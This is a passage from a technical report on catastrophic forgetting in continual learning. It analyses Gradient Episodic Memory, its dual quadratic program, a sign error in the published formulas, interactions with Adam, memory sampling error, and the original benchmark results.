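Shortening the step makes the curvature term negligible for one step, but its effect can still add up over thousands. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two parameters and the old loss $\lVert\theta\rVert^2/2$. Every step is perpendicular to the old gradient, so every inner product is exactly zero, yet each step moves the parameters slightly further from the minimum. If each step's length is a fraction $a$ of the current distance from the minimum, the old loss grows by a factor of $1+a^2$ per step. For $a=0.05$ that is 0.25% per step, and after 1,000 steps the old loss is about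 12 times as large.

Reusing an old gradient makes this much worse. If the method recomputes the gradient only every $r$ steps, the parameters move in a straight line between refreshes, and the loss grows by a factor of $1+r^2a^2$ over each stretch of $r$ steps. With $r=8$ and the same $a$, 1,000 steps multiply the loss by more than 100 million. The inner products with the stored gradient are still zero, but those with the current gradient are negative from the second step of each stretch onward.

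Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, treats the total damage from a whole task as a single quantity. His starting point is a network whose feature extractor is frozen, so that only a linear output layer with weights $w$ learns. The network first learns task A perfectly under a squared-error loss and then learns task B. If $\Delta$ is the total change in the weights during task B, the rise in task A's loss is exactly

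$$\Delta L_A=\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}\Sigma_A\,\Delta,\qquad \Sigma_A=\mathbb E\left[\phi(x)\,\phi(x)^{\top}\right]$$

Störk calls this the interference energy. The matrix $\Sigma_A$ is an average over the inputs $x$ of task A and describes which feature directions they activate and how strongly. The old gradient is zero at the end of task A, so there is no first-order term, and the inner product at that point gives no information about later forgetting.

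Task A's loss grows with the square of the distance from its optimum. Suppose $\Sigma_A$ has the value 1 in some direction, and training takes 1,000 steps of length 0.001 along it. A single step from the optimum raises the loss by $5\times10^{-7}$. Multiplying that by 1,000 gives 0.0005, but the steps together cover a distance of 1 and raise the loss by 0.5. A method that recomputes the old gradient would detect the conflict at the second step, when the inner product turns negative. Movement in directions that task A's inputs never activate doesn't change its loss, at any distance.

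In Störk's experiments with frozen features, the forgetting predicted by the formula matched the measured forgetting to machine precision over 160 random pairs of tasks. On five two-digit tasks made from small images of digits, with 300 frozen random features, the correlation between the two was 0.999. When he gave two tasks conflicting targets on shared features, ordinary training raised task A's loss by 13.94. Confining the updates to directions that did not harm A kept A intact but left task B with a loss of 13.94. When tasks genuinely conflict, protecting one can shift the loss to the other but cannot remove it.

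The frozen-feature formula becomes less accurate when the whole network trains. Its correlation with measured forgetting was about 0.93 to 0.95 for shallow networks at moderate step sizes and fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for deeper ones. Störk's correction replaces $\Sigma_A$ with the Hessian of the old loss averaged along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones, with more weight near the start. In a test with a learning rate of 0.4, this raised the correlation from 0.77–0.87 to 1.00 at every depth. That improvement is expected, because the corrected formula is a mathematical identity once it includes a term for any remaining old gradient. It also needs the final parameters, at which one evaluation of the old loss already gives the forgetting, so it can explain forgetting afterward but not predict it.

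In another experiment, which is more useful in practice, Störk recomputed the protected directions at every step and kept the total path length fixed. Forgetting fell from 0.134 to 0.00003 as the step size shrank from 0.1 to 0.003, but it stayed near 0.5 when the directions were fixed at the start. Preventing forgetting therefore requires both fresh gradients and short steps.

In principle, a trial step would detect each small rise in the old loss, but a rise of 0.25% is hard to distinguish from the noise between batches, and a check that tolerates small increases lets them add up. Comparing the old loss with its value at the end of the old task, instead of one step earlier, solves this but requires storing one number per example.

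### Optimisers that change the step

GEM and similar methods check a new gradient against an old one. If the two conflict, they project the new gradient to the nearest vector whose inner product with the old one is not negative. This protects the old loss if the parameters then move directly against the projected gradient, but many optimisers can move them in a different direction. Momentum follows a running average of recent gradients. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so parameters with small gradients move about as far as parameters with large ones.

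Suppose the old gradient is $(1,-4)$ and the new one is $(3,5)$. Their inner product is $3-20=-17$, so they conflict. The projection replaces the new gradient with the nearest vector that doesn't conflict with the old one, which is $(4,1)$, since $4-4=0$. On its first step, Adam divides each entry by its absolute value, which turns $(4,1)$ into $(1,1)$. The inner product with the old gradient is now $1-4=-3$, and at a learning rate of 0.001 the old loss rises by about 0.003. Adam would also have turned the original $(3,5)$ into $(1,1)$, so the projection has no effect on this step.

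Momentum alone is less troublesome. If every recent gradient satisfied the constraint against the same old gradient, so does their average. But the average can violate the constraint if the old gradient has changed in the meantime. Take one parameter with an old gradient of $+1$, a current gradient of $+1$ and a running average of $-1$ from earlier steps. If the average gives the past a weight of 0.9, the new direction is $-0.9+0.1=-0.8$. A step using only the current gradient would lower the old loss, but this step raises it. The constraint also doesn't cover weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Singh and colleagues prove that removing every component along the stored gradients leaves only second-order harm to the old losses, but their proof does not cover the momentum and weight decay in their full update rule.

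Several papers describe the mismatch with Adam. *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026) generalizes the example above, showing that Adam's scaling can move an allowed direction out of the allowed set. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) reports that agents learning a sequence of games forgot when their projected gradients passed through Adam, so it projects Adam's output instead. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) compares three schemes and also chooses to project the step Adam computes from the full gradient, because the applied update then stays within the allowed directions and keeps its proper scale.

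Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, measured the effect in a 256-million-parameter language model. Their projection only weakened the gradient along old directions, by a fraction $\alpha$. This also shrinks Adam's divisor there, which should make the effective learning rate $1/(1-\alpha)$ times larger and so undo much of the protection. In a run with two tasks and $\alpha=0.5$, the predicted factor was 2.0 and the measured one 2.14. In further runs the model learned eight text domains in turn, and they fed the raw or the projected gradient separately into each of Adam's two averages:

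| Average of the gradient | Average of its square | Forgetting score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Raw | 12.6 |
| Raw | Projected | 12.1 |
| Projected | Projected | 11.0 |
| Projected | Raw | 9.1 |

The usual arrangement, in the third row, achieves less than half the reduction of the fourth. On a harder sequence with heavily overlapping domains, however, the fix scored 14.1 at a fixed strength, worse than the 13.2 with no protection. It helped there only when the projection also weakened as the overlap grew, which lowered the score to 9.4.

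Ma and colleagues got a result that seems to contradict the advice to project last. They fine-tuned Mistral, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to label film reviews with invented codes, then retested it on 23 questions it had answered correctly before. Without protection, it answered 5.43% correctly. Accuracy was 97.83% when they projected the gradient before Adam, against the average gradient of 48 other old questions, and 7.07% when they projected the step after Adam. On two further sets of 60 old questions, projecting before Adam gave only 54.58%, but projecting after Adam gave 3.65%.

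A likely reason is that projecting only the final step leaves the conflicting gradient in Adam's running average, so the next step moves in a similar direction. In Hu and colleagues' table, most of the benefit came from projecting the average of the gradient, which is consistent with this explanation. A single averaged constraint also removes at most one direction from the step. With a separate constraint for each kind of old question, the late projection kept 70.65% of the 23 answers. The mismatch may matter less in other settings. When Störk fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on four kinds of text, checking the Adam-scaled update instead of the raw gradient gave no improvement (an average final loss of 3.983 against 3.981).

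A trial step catches the mismatch only if it goes through the real optimiser, with its stored averages and weight decay. A trial step along the plain gradient tests a different update from the one the optimiser applies.

### Old data outside the memory

So far the old loss has been the loss on the examples at hand, but what matters is the loss on all the old data, which a small memory can misrepresent. Suppose 80% of a task's examples have an inner product of $+0.1$ with the new gradient and 20% have $-1$. The average is $-0.12$, so the step harms the task. But a random memory of five examples contains none of the harmful ones with probability $0.8^5$, or 33%, and then every stored example has a positive inner product, which wrongly indicates transfer.

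*Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) bounds this error for GEM. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the update's inner product with the gradient of the full old data is at most $\Delta$ lower than its inner product with the memory gradient. One part of $\Delta$ depends on how varied the possible updates are. The other is proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ for a memory of $n$ examples, so halving that part takes four times as many examples. The paper proposes two remedies. The first requires a clearly positive inner product instead of a non-negative one, and the second imposes separate constraints on parts of the memory or of the network. The first raised average accuracy by 1.85 points on Permuted MNIST and 1.55 points on Rotated MNIST. Both restrict the update further, which can slow learning of the new task.

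Ma and colleagues measured the sampling error alongside the other failures. In another set of runs with Mistral, they projected the actual step after Adam and tracked the loss on 12 old questions that the constraint did not use. They split the total change over 128 steps into four parts:

| Source of the constraint gradient | Inner products with that gradient | Gradient out of date | Different old questions | Curvature and numerical error | Total change in loss |
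|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 questions, refreshed every 8 steps | −2.10 | +1.94 | +0.33 | +0.47 | +0.64 |
| 12 questions, refreshed every step | −0.52 | 0 | +0.46 | +0.33 | +0.27 |
| 48 questions, refreshed every step | −0.60 | 0 | +0.24 | +0.34 | −0.02 |

Based on the first column alone, the old loss should have fallen in all three cases. Using fresh gradients removed the second error, and using four times as many questions roughly halved the third, but the error from curvature remained. The constraint still helped, since the loss rose by 1.56 without it.

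The gap can be much wider when a method also trains on its memory. In *Repeated Augmented Rehearsal*, Zhang, Bifet and colleagues (2022) replayed 100 stored images per task on Split miniImageNet, with ten updates for every incoming batch. After the second task, the loss was 2.1 on the first task's stored images and 7.9 on its test images. Part of that gap is the usual difference between training and test data, which exists even without forgetting. But a network that has memorised its stored images has small gradients on them, so the inner product approaches zero even if performance on the rest of the old task is getting worse.

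*Rehearsal revealed* (2021) found the same kind of overfitting, which was worse with smaller memories, and reduced it by training on the memory alone for a while after each new task. Zhang and colleagues instead randomly altered the images each time they used them, which improved on plain replay by 9% to 17% across four benchmarks.

A trial step cannot catch this failure, because it tests the same unrepresentative examples. Störk, for example, corrected a network after every update until its outputs on 24 old examples returned to their original values. Forgetting on those examples was about $10^{-14}$, but the loss on other data from the same task was between 0.15 and 0.26.

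The sign can also indicate interference when an update helps the old task. In a simulation with wrong labels in the old training data, training on a new task raised the loss on that data by 1.99 but lowered the loss on fresh old-task data by 3.37, because it erased mistakes the network had memorised. A constraint based on the old training examples preserved those mistakes, and the old task's final loss on fresh data was 22.0. The loss was 8.3 when the constraint used held-out old examples instead, but this advantage disappeared with only 30 of them. Held-out examples are therefore the better check if there are enough of them.

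### Loss and accuracy

Even when the sign correctly predicts whether the old loss rises or falls, accuracy may not improve or worsen with it. Accuracy depends only on whether the correct class has the highest probability, while the loss depends on how high that probability is. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class of three old examples the probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05. It gets two of them right, with an average loss of 1.34. After an update the probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.3. The average loss has fallen to 0.93, but the network now gets all three wrong. The loss can also rise without affecting accuracy. For example, a drop in probability from 0.99 to 0.8 raises an example's loss from 0.01 to 0.22 but leaves the predicted class unchanged.

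The last row above, from Ma and colleagues, is a real case. The loss on the 12 tracked questions barely changed, yet the model kept only 4.35% of the old answers in the separate test of 23 questions. Some of that discrepancy is sampling error again, since the loss on a broader set of old questions rose by 0.32. But a written answer also fails if a single word piece is wrong, and one wrong piece can have little effect on the average loss. In their comparison of projections before and after Adam, the unprotected models gave 960 answers to the two larger sets of old questions, and 886 of them contained the new code labels. The digit classifiers that labelled every old digit as a new one failed in much the same way.

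The margin is a better quantity to watch. It is the score of the correct class or token minus the highest score among the alternatives. Ma and colleagues prove that a model that always picks the highest-scoring continuation keeps the same answer if, at every point in the answer, each score changes by less than half the margin. In a two-class version of their construction, eight steps with inner products of exactly zero moved the margin from 0.5 to −0.78.

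A trial step that records only the loss doesn't show whether a correct answer has become wrong. For a classifier, the same forward pass also gives the predicted labels and margins, so checking them takes almost no extra computation. For a language model, the full test requires generating the answers again, which is much slower. It also measures accuracy at only one moment, and accuracy can drop temporarily. With the early projection, Mistral's score on the 23 questions was down to 29.89% after 16 steps but ended at 97.83%.

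## GEM: one constraint for each earlier task

GEM uses the inner product, a first-order estimate of interference, to correct each update before applying it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato wanted to lower the loss on the new data without raising the loss on any earlier task. Two approximations turn this goal into a rule that uses only gradients and their inner products.

### From old losses to inner products

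GEM keeps a separate memory for each task. Let $\mathcal M_k$ be the stored examples of task $k$ and $\ell(\theta,\mathcal M_k)$ the average loss on them. For each new batch $B$ of task $t$, the ideal update would solve

$$\min_\theta\ \ell(\theta,B)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell(\theta,\mathcal M_k)\le\ell(\theta_{t-1},\mathcal M_k)\ \text{ for all } k<t,$$

where $\theta_{t-1}$ denotes the parameters at the end of the previous task. Solving this exactly for every batch would be a training problem in its own right.

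Lopez-Paz and Ranzato first compare the loss on each earlier task's memory with its value at the previous step, instead of its value at the end of the previous task. If no step raises this loss, it cannot end up higher than it started. They point out that this removes the need to keep a copy of the old network. The original constraint doesn't need a copy either, since storing one number per task (the loss on its memory when the previous task ended) would be enough.

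Suppose the loss on task 1's memory falls from 0.5 to 0.3 while the network learns task 3. Later steps could raise it back to 0.5 under the original constraint, but not above 0.3 under the stepwise one. But the stepwise constraint is more lenient after a mistake. If curvature pushes the loss up to 0.6, the next step only has to avoid raising it above 0.6, so small errors can add up, as the previous section described.

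The other approximation is local linearity. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the memory loss of task $k$. A step $\theta-\eta z$ changes that loss by about $-\eta\,z\cdot g_k$, so the loss does not rise if $z\cdot g_k\ge 0$. For the plain step, $z$ is the gradient $g$ of the new batch, and the condition becomes

$$g\cdot g_k\ge 0\quad\text{for all } k<t.$$

If this holds for every earlier task, GEM takes the plain step.

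Because $g_k$ is an average over the stored examples of one task, the loss on an individual example can still rise. But each task has its own constraint, so a gain on one task cannot offset harm to another. Chaudhry and colleagues note that this gives GEM better guarantees against the worst forgetting on any single task than their more efficient variant, A-GEM, which protects only the average over all earlier tasks.

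The constraints are inequalities, so they allow an old task's loss to fall but not to rise. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato contrast this with distillation, which trains a network to keep its old outputs and so rules out improvement on old tasks. In the earlier two-parameter example, the new gradient is $g=(1,0)$ and the old gradients are $g_1=(-1,2)$ and $g_2=(1,0)$. If the constraints required both old losses to stay the same, the update would have to be perpendicular to both old gradients. The only such vector is $(0,0)$, so the network could not learn. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) lists the possibility of improving on old tasks among GEM's main benefits, especially over methods that penalise changes to important parameters.

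### The nearest allowed update

If the plain step violates at least one constraint, GEM replaces $g$ with the nearest vector that satisfies all of them:

$$\min_z\ \tfrac12\lVert z-g\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad z\cdot g_k\ge 0\ \text{ for all } k<t$$

Each constraint limits $z$ to one side of a flat boundary through the origin. Together, the constraints limit $z$ to a cone. The zero vector satisfies every constraint, so the problem always has a solution.

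In the example, the plain step violates only the constraint for the first old task. The nearest allowed vector is $(0.8,\,0.4)$. Its effects at a learning rate of 0.1 are:

| Loss | Plain step $(1,0)$ | Projected step $(0.8,\,0.4)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Old task 1 | $+0.1$ | $0$ |
| Old task 2 | $-0.1$ | $-0.08$ |
| New batch | $-0.1$ | $-0.08$ |

The projected step lowers the new task's loss to first order unless the step is zero, because $g\cdot z=\lVert z\rVert^2$ for any projection onto such a cone. Here both sides equal 0.8.

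GEM has to handle all the constraints together, because repairing one violation can create another. Suppose a third old task has the gradient $g_3=(1,-3)$. The plain step would help this task, since $g\cdot g_3=1$. But the projected update $(0.8,\,0.4)$ would harm the task, since its inner product with $g_3$ is $0.8-1.2=-0.4$. The nearest vector that satisfies all three constraints is $(0,0)$, so the network learns nothing from this batch.

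This happens because $3g_1+2g_3=(-1,0)$, the opposite of the new gradient. In general, the projection is zero exactly when some non-negative weighted sum of the old gradients cancels the new one. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* warns that the growing number of constraints could lead to very poor learning on new tasks.

Such a complete block is easy to construct with two parameters but much less likely in a real network, which has far more parameters than constraints. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's MNIST network has 89,610 parameters, and 20 tasks give at most 19 constraints. Liu and colleagues measured GEM's accuracy on each of 20 tasks right after training on that task. On Permuted MNIST it was 85.2%, against 85.6% for a network without any protection. The figures were 86.2% and 87.7% on Rotated MNIST, and 75.0% and 74.1% on Split CIFAR. So the constraints reduced accuracy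 on new tasks by at most about 1.5 points in these tests, but the results are weak evidence about sequences of hundreds of tasks.

### One unknown per earlier task

The projection problem is a quadratic program, meaning that it minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. It has one unknown per network parameter, about 1.1 million for Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's CIFAR network. Every quadratic program has a dual, a companion problem with one unknown per constraint. For GEM, the dual is far smaller than the original problem, and solving it gives the same projected gradient.

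To derive it, stack the old gradients as the rows of a matrix $G$, so that the constraints become $Gz\ge 0$. Give each constraint a multiplier $v_k\ge 0$ and form the Lagrangian

$$L(z,v)=\tfrac12\lVert z-g\rVert^2-v^\top Gz.$$

A violated constraint makes $v_k\,(z\cdot g_k)$ negative, which raises $L$, so the multiplier acts as a price on violations. For fixed $v$, the minimum over $z$ is where the derivative $z-g-G^\top v$ is zero:

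$$z=g+G^\top v=g+\sum_{k<t}v_k\,g_k$$

The corrected update is therefore the new gradient plus some non-negative amount of each old gradient. Substituting it into $L$ gives $-\tfrac12 v^\top GG^\top v-(Gg)^\top v$. The best multipliers maximise this expression, or equivalently solve

$$\min_{v\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\,v^\top GG^\top v+(Gg)^\top v.$$

The matrix $GG^\top$ contains the inner products between old gradients, and the vector $Gg$ contains their inner products with the new one. Once these are computed, the size of the network no longer affects the dual problem, which has only 19 unknowns for the last of 20 tasks. Adding the constant $\tfrac12\,g\cdot g$ turns the objective into $\tfrac12\lVert g+G^\top v\rVert^2$. Solving the dual therefore finds the shortest vector obtainable by adding non-negative multiples of the old gradients to the new one.

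For the example with two old tasks,

$$GG^\top=\begin{pmatrix}5&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Gg=\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix},$$

so the function to minimise is $\tfrac12\left(5v_1^2-2v_1v_2+v_2^2\right)-v_1+v_2$. The solution is $v=(0.2,\,0)$. At this point the slope in $v_1$ is $5\cdot 0.2-0-1=0$. The slope in $v_2$ is $-0.2+0+1=0.8$, so only a negative $v_2$ could reduce the function further, and the constraint forbids that. The update is

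$$(1,0)+0.2\cdot(-1,2)=(0.8,\,0.4).$$

The two slopes, 0 and 0.8, are also the inner products of the corrected update with the two old gradients. A multiplier can be positive only if the corresponding inner product is zero, so GEM adds an old task's gradient only until the update is no longer predicted to harm that task.

### A misplaced minus sign

The published formulas for GEM contain a sign error. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define $G=-(g_1,\dots,g_{t-1})$ but write the constraint as $Gz\ge 0$. Taken literally, this allows only updates that harm the earlier tasks or leave them unchanged. In the example, the printed formulas give $v=(0,1)$ and the update $(0,0)$, although $(0.8,\,0.4)$ would harm neither old task. Chaudhry and colleagues repeat the minus sign in their summary of GEM.

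*A Fixed Version of Quadratic Program in Gradient Episodic Memory* (Zhou and Li, 2021) corrects the derivation by keeping the minus sign, reversing the constraint to $Gz\le 0$, and changing the dual to match. This is equivalent to using the old gradients with a plus sign, as this report does. The error did not affect the experiments, because the official code, Facebook's *GradientEpisodicMemory*, also uses the plus sign.

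### The constant γ

So far GEM only prevents the old losses from rising. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato report that adding a small constant $\gamma\ge 0$ to the solution $v$ favoured updates that improve the old tasks. The official code does something slightly different. It solves the dual with the condition $v_k\ge\gamma$ in place of $v_k\ge 0$. With $\gamma=0.5$, the two versions give different updates in the example:

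| Version | $v$ | Update | Change in old loss 1 | Change in old loss 2 | Change in new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without $\gamma$ | $(0.2,\,0)$ | $(0.8,\,0.4)$ | $0$ | $-0.08$ | $-0.08$ |
| Paper: add $\gamma$ afterwards | $(0.7,\,0.5)$ | $(0.8,\,1.4)$ | $-0.2$ | $-0.08$ | $-0.08$ |
| Code: require $v_k\ge\gamma$ | $(0.5,\,0.5)$ | $(1,\,1)$ | $-0.1$ | $-0.1$ | $-0.1$ |

The version in the code has a simple interpretation. Write each multiplier as $v_k=\gamma+w_k$ with $w_k\ge 0$. The update becomes

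$$z=\Big(g+\gamma\sum_{k<t}g_k\Big)+\sum_{k<t}w_k\,g_k,$$

which is the ordinary GEM projection applied to the vector in brackets. That vector is the gradient of the new loss plus $\gamma$ times the memory loss of every earlier task. In other words, whenever GEM corrects a step, it also trains on its memory. With $\gamma=0.5$, the memories of the 19 earlier tasks have a combined weight of 9.5 during the twentieth task, against 1 for the new batch. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tried values from 0 to 1, and 0.5 was the best on all three of their benchmarks.

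Adding $\gamma$ removes the guarantee for the new loss. Suppose the only old task has gradient $(-3,0)$, and $g=(1,0)$ as before. Without $\gamma$, the projection is zero. With $\gamma=0.5$, the update is $(1,0)+0.5\cdot(-3,0)=(-0.5,\,0)$, which lowers the old loss and raises the new one. The code also applies $\gamma$ only when at least one inner product is negative. With $\gamma=0.5$, an inner product of $-0.001$ with a single task is therefore enough to add half of every old gradient to the update, but the code adds nothing if that inner product is zero and no other is negative.

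Liu and colleagues attribute the accuracy gains reported earlier for this constant to a safety margin against an unrepresentative memory. They treat the condition $v_k\ge\gamma$ as equivalent to requiring every inner product to exceed a positive constant, but the two are not quite equivalent. With $\gamma=0.1$, the update in the example is $(0.88,\,0.44)$, and its inner product with $g_1$ is still exactly zero. The gains may come as much from training on the memory as from a safety margin, and the experiments do not separate the two explanations.

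### The algorithm

The full procedure, with $\gamma$ as in the official code, is short:

```
for each task t = 1, 2, ..., T:
    for each batch B of task t:
        store B in the memory of task t (overwrite the oldest if full)
        for each earlier task k < t:
            g_k = gradient of the average loss on the memory of task k
        g = gradient of the loss on B
        if g · g_k < 0 for at least one k:
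            find v with every v_k ≥ γ that minimises
                ½ vᵀGGᵀv + (Gg)ᵀv      (the rows of G are the g_k)
            g = g + sum of v_k g_k over all k < t
        θ = θ − η g
```

The code recomputes every $g_k$ at every step from all the stored examples of task $k$, so the old gradients are always up to date. With 256 stored examples per task, each batch of ten new images in the twentieth task requires gradients on $19\times256=4{,}864$ stored images. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato list the backward pass for each earlier task as a weakness, and Chaudhry and colleagues designed A-GEM to avoid it.

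The code also adds 0.001 to the diagonal of $GG^\top$, which keeps the problem solvable when old gradients are nearly parallel. The solver runs on the CPU, so a network training on a GPU must send its gradients to the CPU and back, as *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* points out.

### The original experiments

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM in 2017 on Permuted MNIST, Rotated MNIST and Split CIFAR, each with 20 tasks. They trained on each task in a single pass with batches of ten, or 100 updates per MNIST task and 250 per CIFAR task. They used plain gradient descent, so they avoided the mismatch that Adam creates between the projected gradient and the actual step. The MNIST network had two hidden layers of 100 units and the same ten outputs for every task. For CIFAR they used a small residual network with a separate output layer per task.

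In the main runs GEM stored 256 examples per task, or 5,120 in total. This is about a tenth of the CIFAR training images and a quarter of the MNIST images the network saw. The MNIST memory is therefore large compared with later work, which often stores only a few examples per class.

They compared GEM with several alternatives:

- **No protection:** one network trained on the tasks in order.
- **Independent networks:** one network per task, each with a twentieth of the hidden units.
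- **Separate input layers:** one network with its own input layer for each task.
- **Elastic weight consolidation:** the penalty on changes to important parameters, described earlier.

On Permuted MNIST, GEM reached an average accuracy of 82.6%, against 75.6% with separate input layers, 61.9% with elastic weight consolidation, 60.2% without protection and 45.2% with independent networks. Its backward transfer was slightly positive, at $+0.025$. Accuracy on the first task rose from 72.9% just after training on it to 80.2% at the end of the sequence. Since the tasks have unrelated inputs, there is little reason to expect the later ones to help the first this much. Part of the rise probably comes from the constant $\gamma$, which keeps the network training on stored images from a task it otherwise trained on only once.

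*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* also tests two and five passes over each Rotated MNIST task before the next one. The table gives average accuracy and backward transfer for each number of passes.

| Method | Accuracy, 1 pass | Accuracy, 2 passes | Accuracy, 5 passes | Backward transfer, 1 pass | Backward transfer, 2 passes | Backward transfer, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
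| No protection | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.43 | −0.08 | −0.25 | −0.40 |
| Independent networks | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Separate input layers | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.02 | −0.11 | −0.28 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.61 | −0.19 | −0.17 | −0.11 |
| GEM | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Joint training on shuffled data | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | – | – | – |

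More passes over the data hurt the unprotected network and the one with separate input layers. GEM improved with more passes, although its backward transfer dropped a little with each increase.

With one pass over the data, GEM outperformed joint training, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato describe as an upper bound. The bound does not strictly apply because joint training used each image only once, while GEM computed gradients on its stored images at every step. With five passes, the two performed equally well.

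The value of $+0.05$ for GEM may be too high. The accuracy matrix in the appendix gives $+0.005$ for one pass, with the same average accuracy of 0.86. The table and the appendix also give different values for the independent networks (0.56 and 0.62), so the numbers may come from different runs. With either value, GEM forgot almost nothing on average.

The unprotected network's backward transfer of $-0.08$ is also misleading, because the network had learned little that it could forget. With its best learning rate for this benchmark, 0.003, it classified only 27.8% of the first task's test images correctly after training on that task. GEM, with its best learning rate of 0.1, reached 71.5% at the same point.

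The results probably also depend on the tasks being ordered by angle. In the official code, the first task's angle is between 0 and 9 degrees, the second's is between 9 and 18, and so on up to 180. Each task therefore resembles the one before it, and the network can often classify digits at an angle it has not trained on yet. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measured this as forward transfer, the accuracy on each task just before training on it minus the accuracy of the untrained network. Forward transfer was 0.66 for GEM, 0.55 for elastic weight consolidation and 0.43 without protection.

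On Split CIFAR they compared GEM with iCaRL, which also stores old examples. iCaRL classifies a new image by finding the class whose stored examples have the most similar average output, and it uses distillation to limit changes in the network's outputs on stored examples. Both methods had the same total memory:

| Stored examples | Examples per class | GEM accuracy | iCaRL accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
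| 200 | 2 | 0.487 | 0.436 |
| 1,280 | about 13 | 0.579 | 0.494 |
| 2,560 | about 26 | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| 5,120 | about 51 | 0.654 | 0.508 |

GEM's lead grew from 5 points at the smallest memory to almost 15 at the largest. The unprotected network scored 0.463, so GEM with two examples per class was only slightly better. A larger memory helps GEM because it makes each $g_k$ a better estimate of the old task's gradient and gives the $\gamma$ term more images to train on.

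The conditions favoured GEM over iCaRL. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato note that iCaRL was originally allowed several passes over the data, but here it had only one. They also used their own implementation of iCaRL and gave both methods the task identity of each test image, which iCaRL was designed to work without.

The GEM paper reports each method's best result from a search over a range of settings, which requires many passes over the task sequence. The official scripts run each method with a single random seed, and the tables have no error bars. Gaps of 20 points are too large for this to matter, but the small differences in backward transfer are less certain.

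Liu and colleagues' later runs, with five times as many images per MNIST task and random instead of recent examples in memory, gave a similar picture on MNIST:

| Method | Permuted MNIST | Rotated MNIST | Split CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 55.2% | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 57.0% | 65.7% | 70.1% |
| MER | 83.7% | 89.0% | 62.2% |
| GEM | 80.5% | 86.7% | 73.6% |

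GEM helped much less on Split CIFAR, where the experiments used a different network with a separate output layer for each task. This network already scored 68.7% without protection, so GEM added only about 5 points. MER, the method that Riemer and colleagues designed to align gradients, beat GEM on both MNIST benchmarks but did worse than no protection on CIFAR. The 2017 ranking of methods therefore depends partly on the benchmark and the network.

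### Why GEM does not simply train on its memory

The comparisons from 2017 leave out random replay, the most obvious alternative. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato dismissed it in one sentence, writing that minimising the new loss together with the memory loss "results in overfitting to the examples stored", but gave no experiment to support this. Inequality constraints seemed safer, because a constraint that already holds has no effect on the update. If the network has memorised the stored images, their losses are close to zero and GEM does not require them to fall further.

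The worry about memorisation also applies to GEM's constraints, because they use gradients on the same stored images, and these gradients become unreliable once the network has memorised the images. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues later found that random replay generalised well even with very small memories, which contradicts the argument that replaying a small memory harms generalisation.

The argument also does not fully describe GEM. Every corrected update contains a non-negative amount of each old gradient, so it is a step on a weighted sum of the new loss and the memory losses. Random replay fixes the weights in advance, while GEM chooses them from the inner products. Without $\gamma$, the weights are as small as the constraints allow, and GEM trains on the memory only as much as it must to cancel the predicted harm. With $\gamma=0.5$, the setting used for all the main results, it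 trains on the memory of every earlier task whenever it corrects a step. The original experiments therefore cannot show that constraints are better than replay, because GEM, the best-performing method, used both.

### Task labels

GEM requires a task label for each training example. It uses the label to store the example in the right memory and to compute one gradient per earlier task. Splitting the memory equally also requires knowing the number of tasks in advance. If that number is unknown, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest shrinking each task's memory as new tasks arrive. A fixed total of 5,120 examples gives 256 per task for 20 tasks but only about 26 for 200, so each constraint becomes less reliable as tasks are added.

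*Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) argues that needing task labels is equivalent to needing to know when the task changes. A method with labels can detect every change, and a method that knows when the changes occur can number the tasks itself if no task returns later. Many real data streams have neither labels nor clear boundaries. If the data change gradually, there is no natural way to divide the old examples into tasks, and so no obvious set of constraints for GEM.

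On the two MNIST benchmarks, GEM classified test images without knowing their task, because all tasks shared the same ten outputs. On CIFAR, it used the task label at test time to restrict its prediction to the five classes of the right task. *A continual learning survey* (2019) accordingly places GEM among the methods for settings where the task is known, and notes that later work extended its constraints to streams without task boundaries. GEM does far worse on CIFAR when it uses a shared classifier for all 100 classes.

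## A-GEM and other versions of the constraint

GEM computes a gradient for every earlier task at every step, so its computation grows with the number of tasks, while A-GEM computes only a single gradient for all earlier tasks. Several related methods also compare a new gradient with old ones, and they differ mainly in which updates they rule out.

### One constraint on the average loss

A-GEM pools the memories of all earlier tasks and draws a random batch from the pool at each step. The gradient of the average loss on this batch is the reference gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$. The update is the vector nearest to the new gradient $g$ that is not predicted to raise that average loss:

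$$\min_z\ \tfrac12\lVert z-g\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad z\cdot g_{\text{ref}}\ge 0$$

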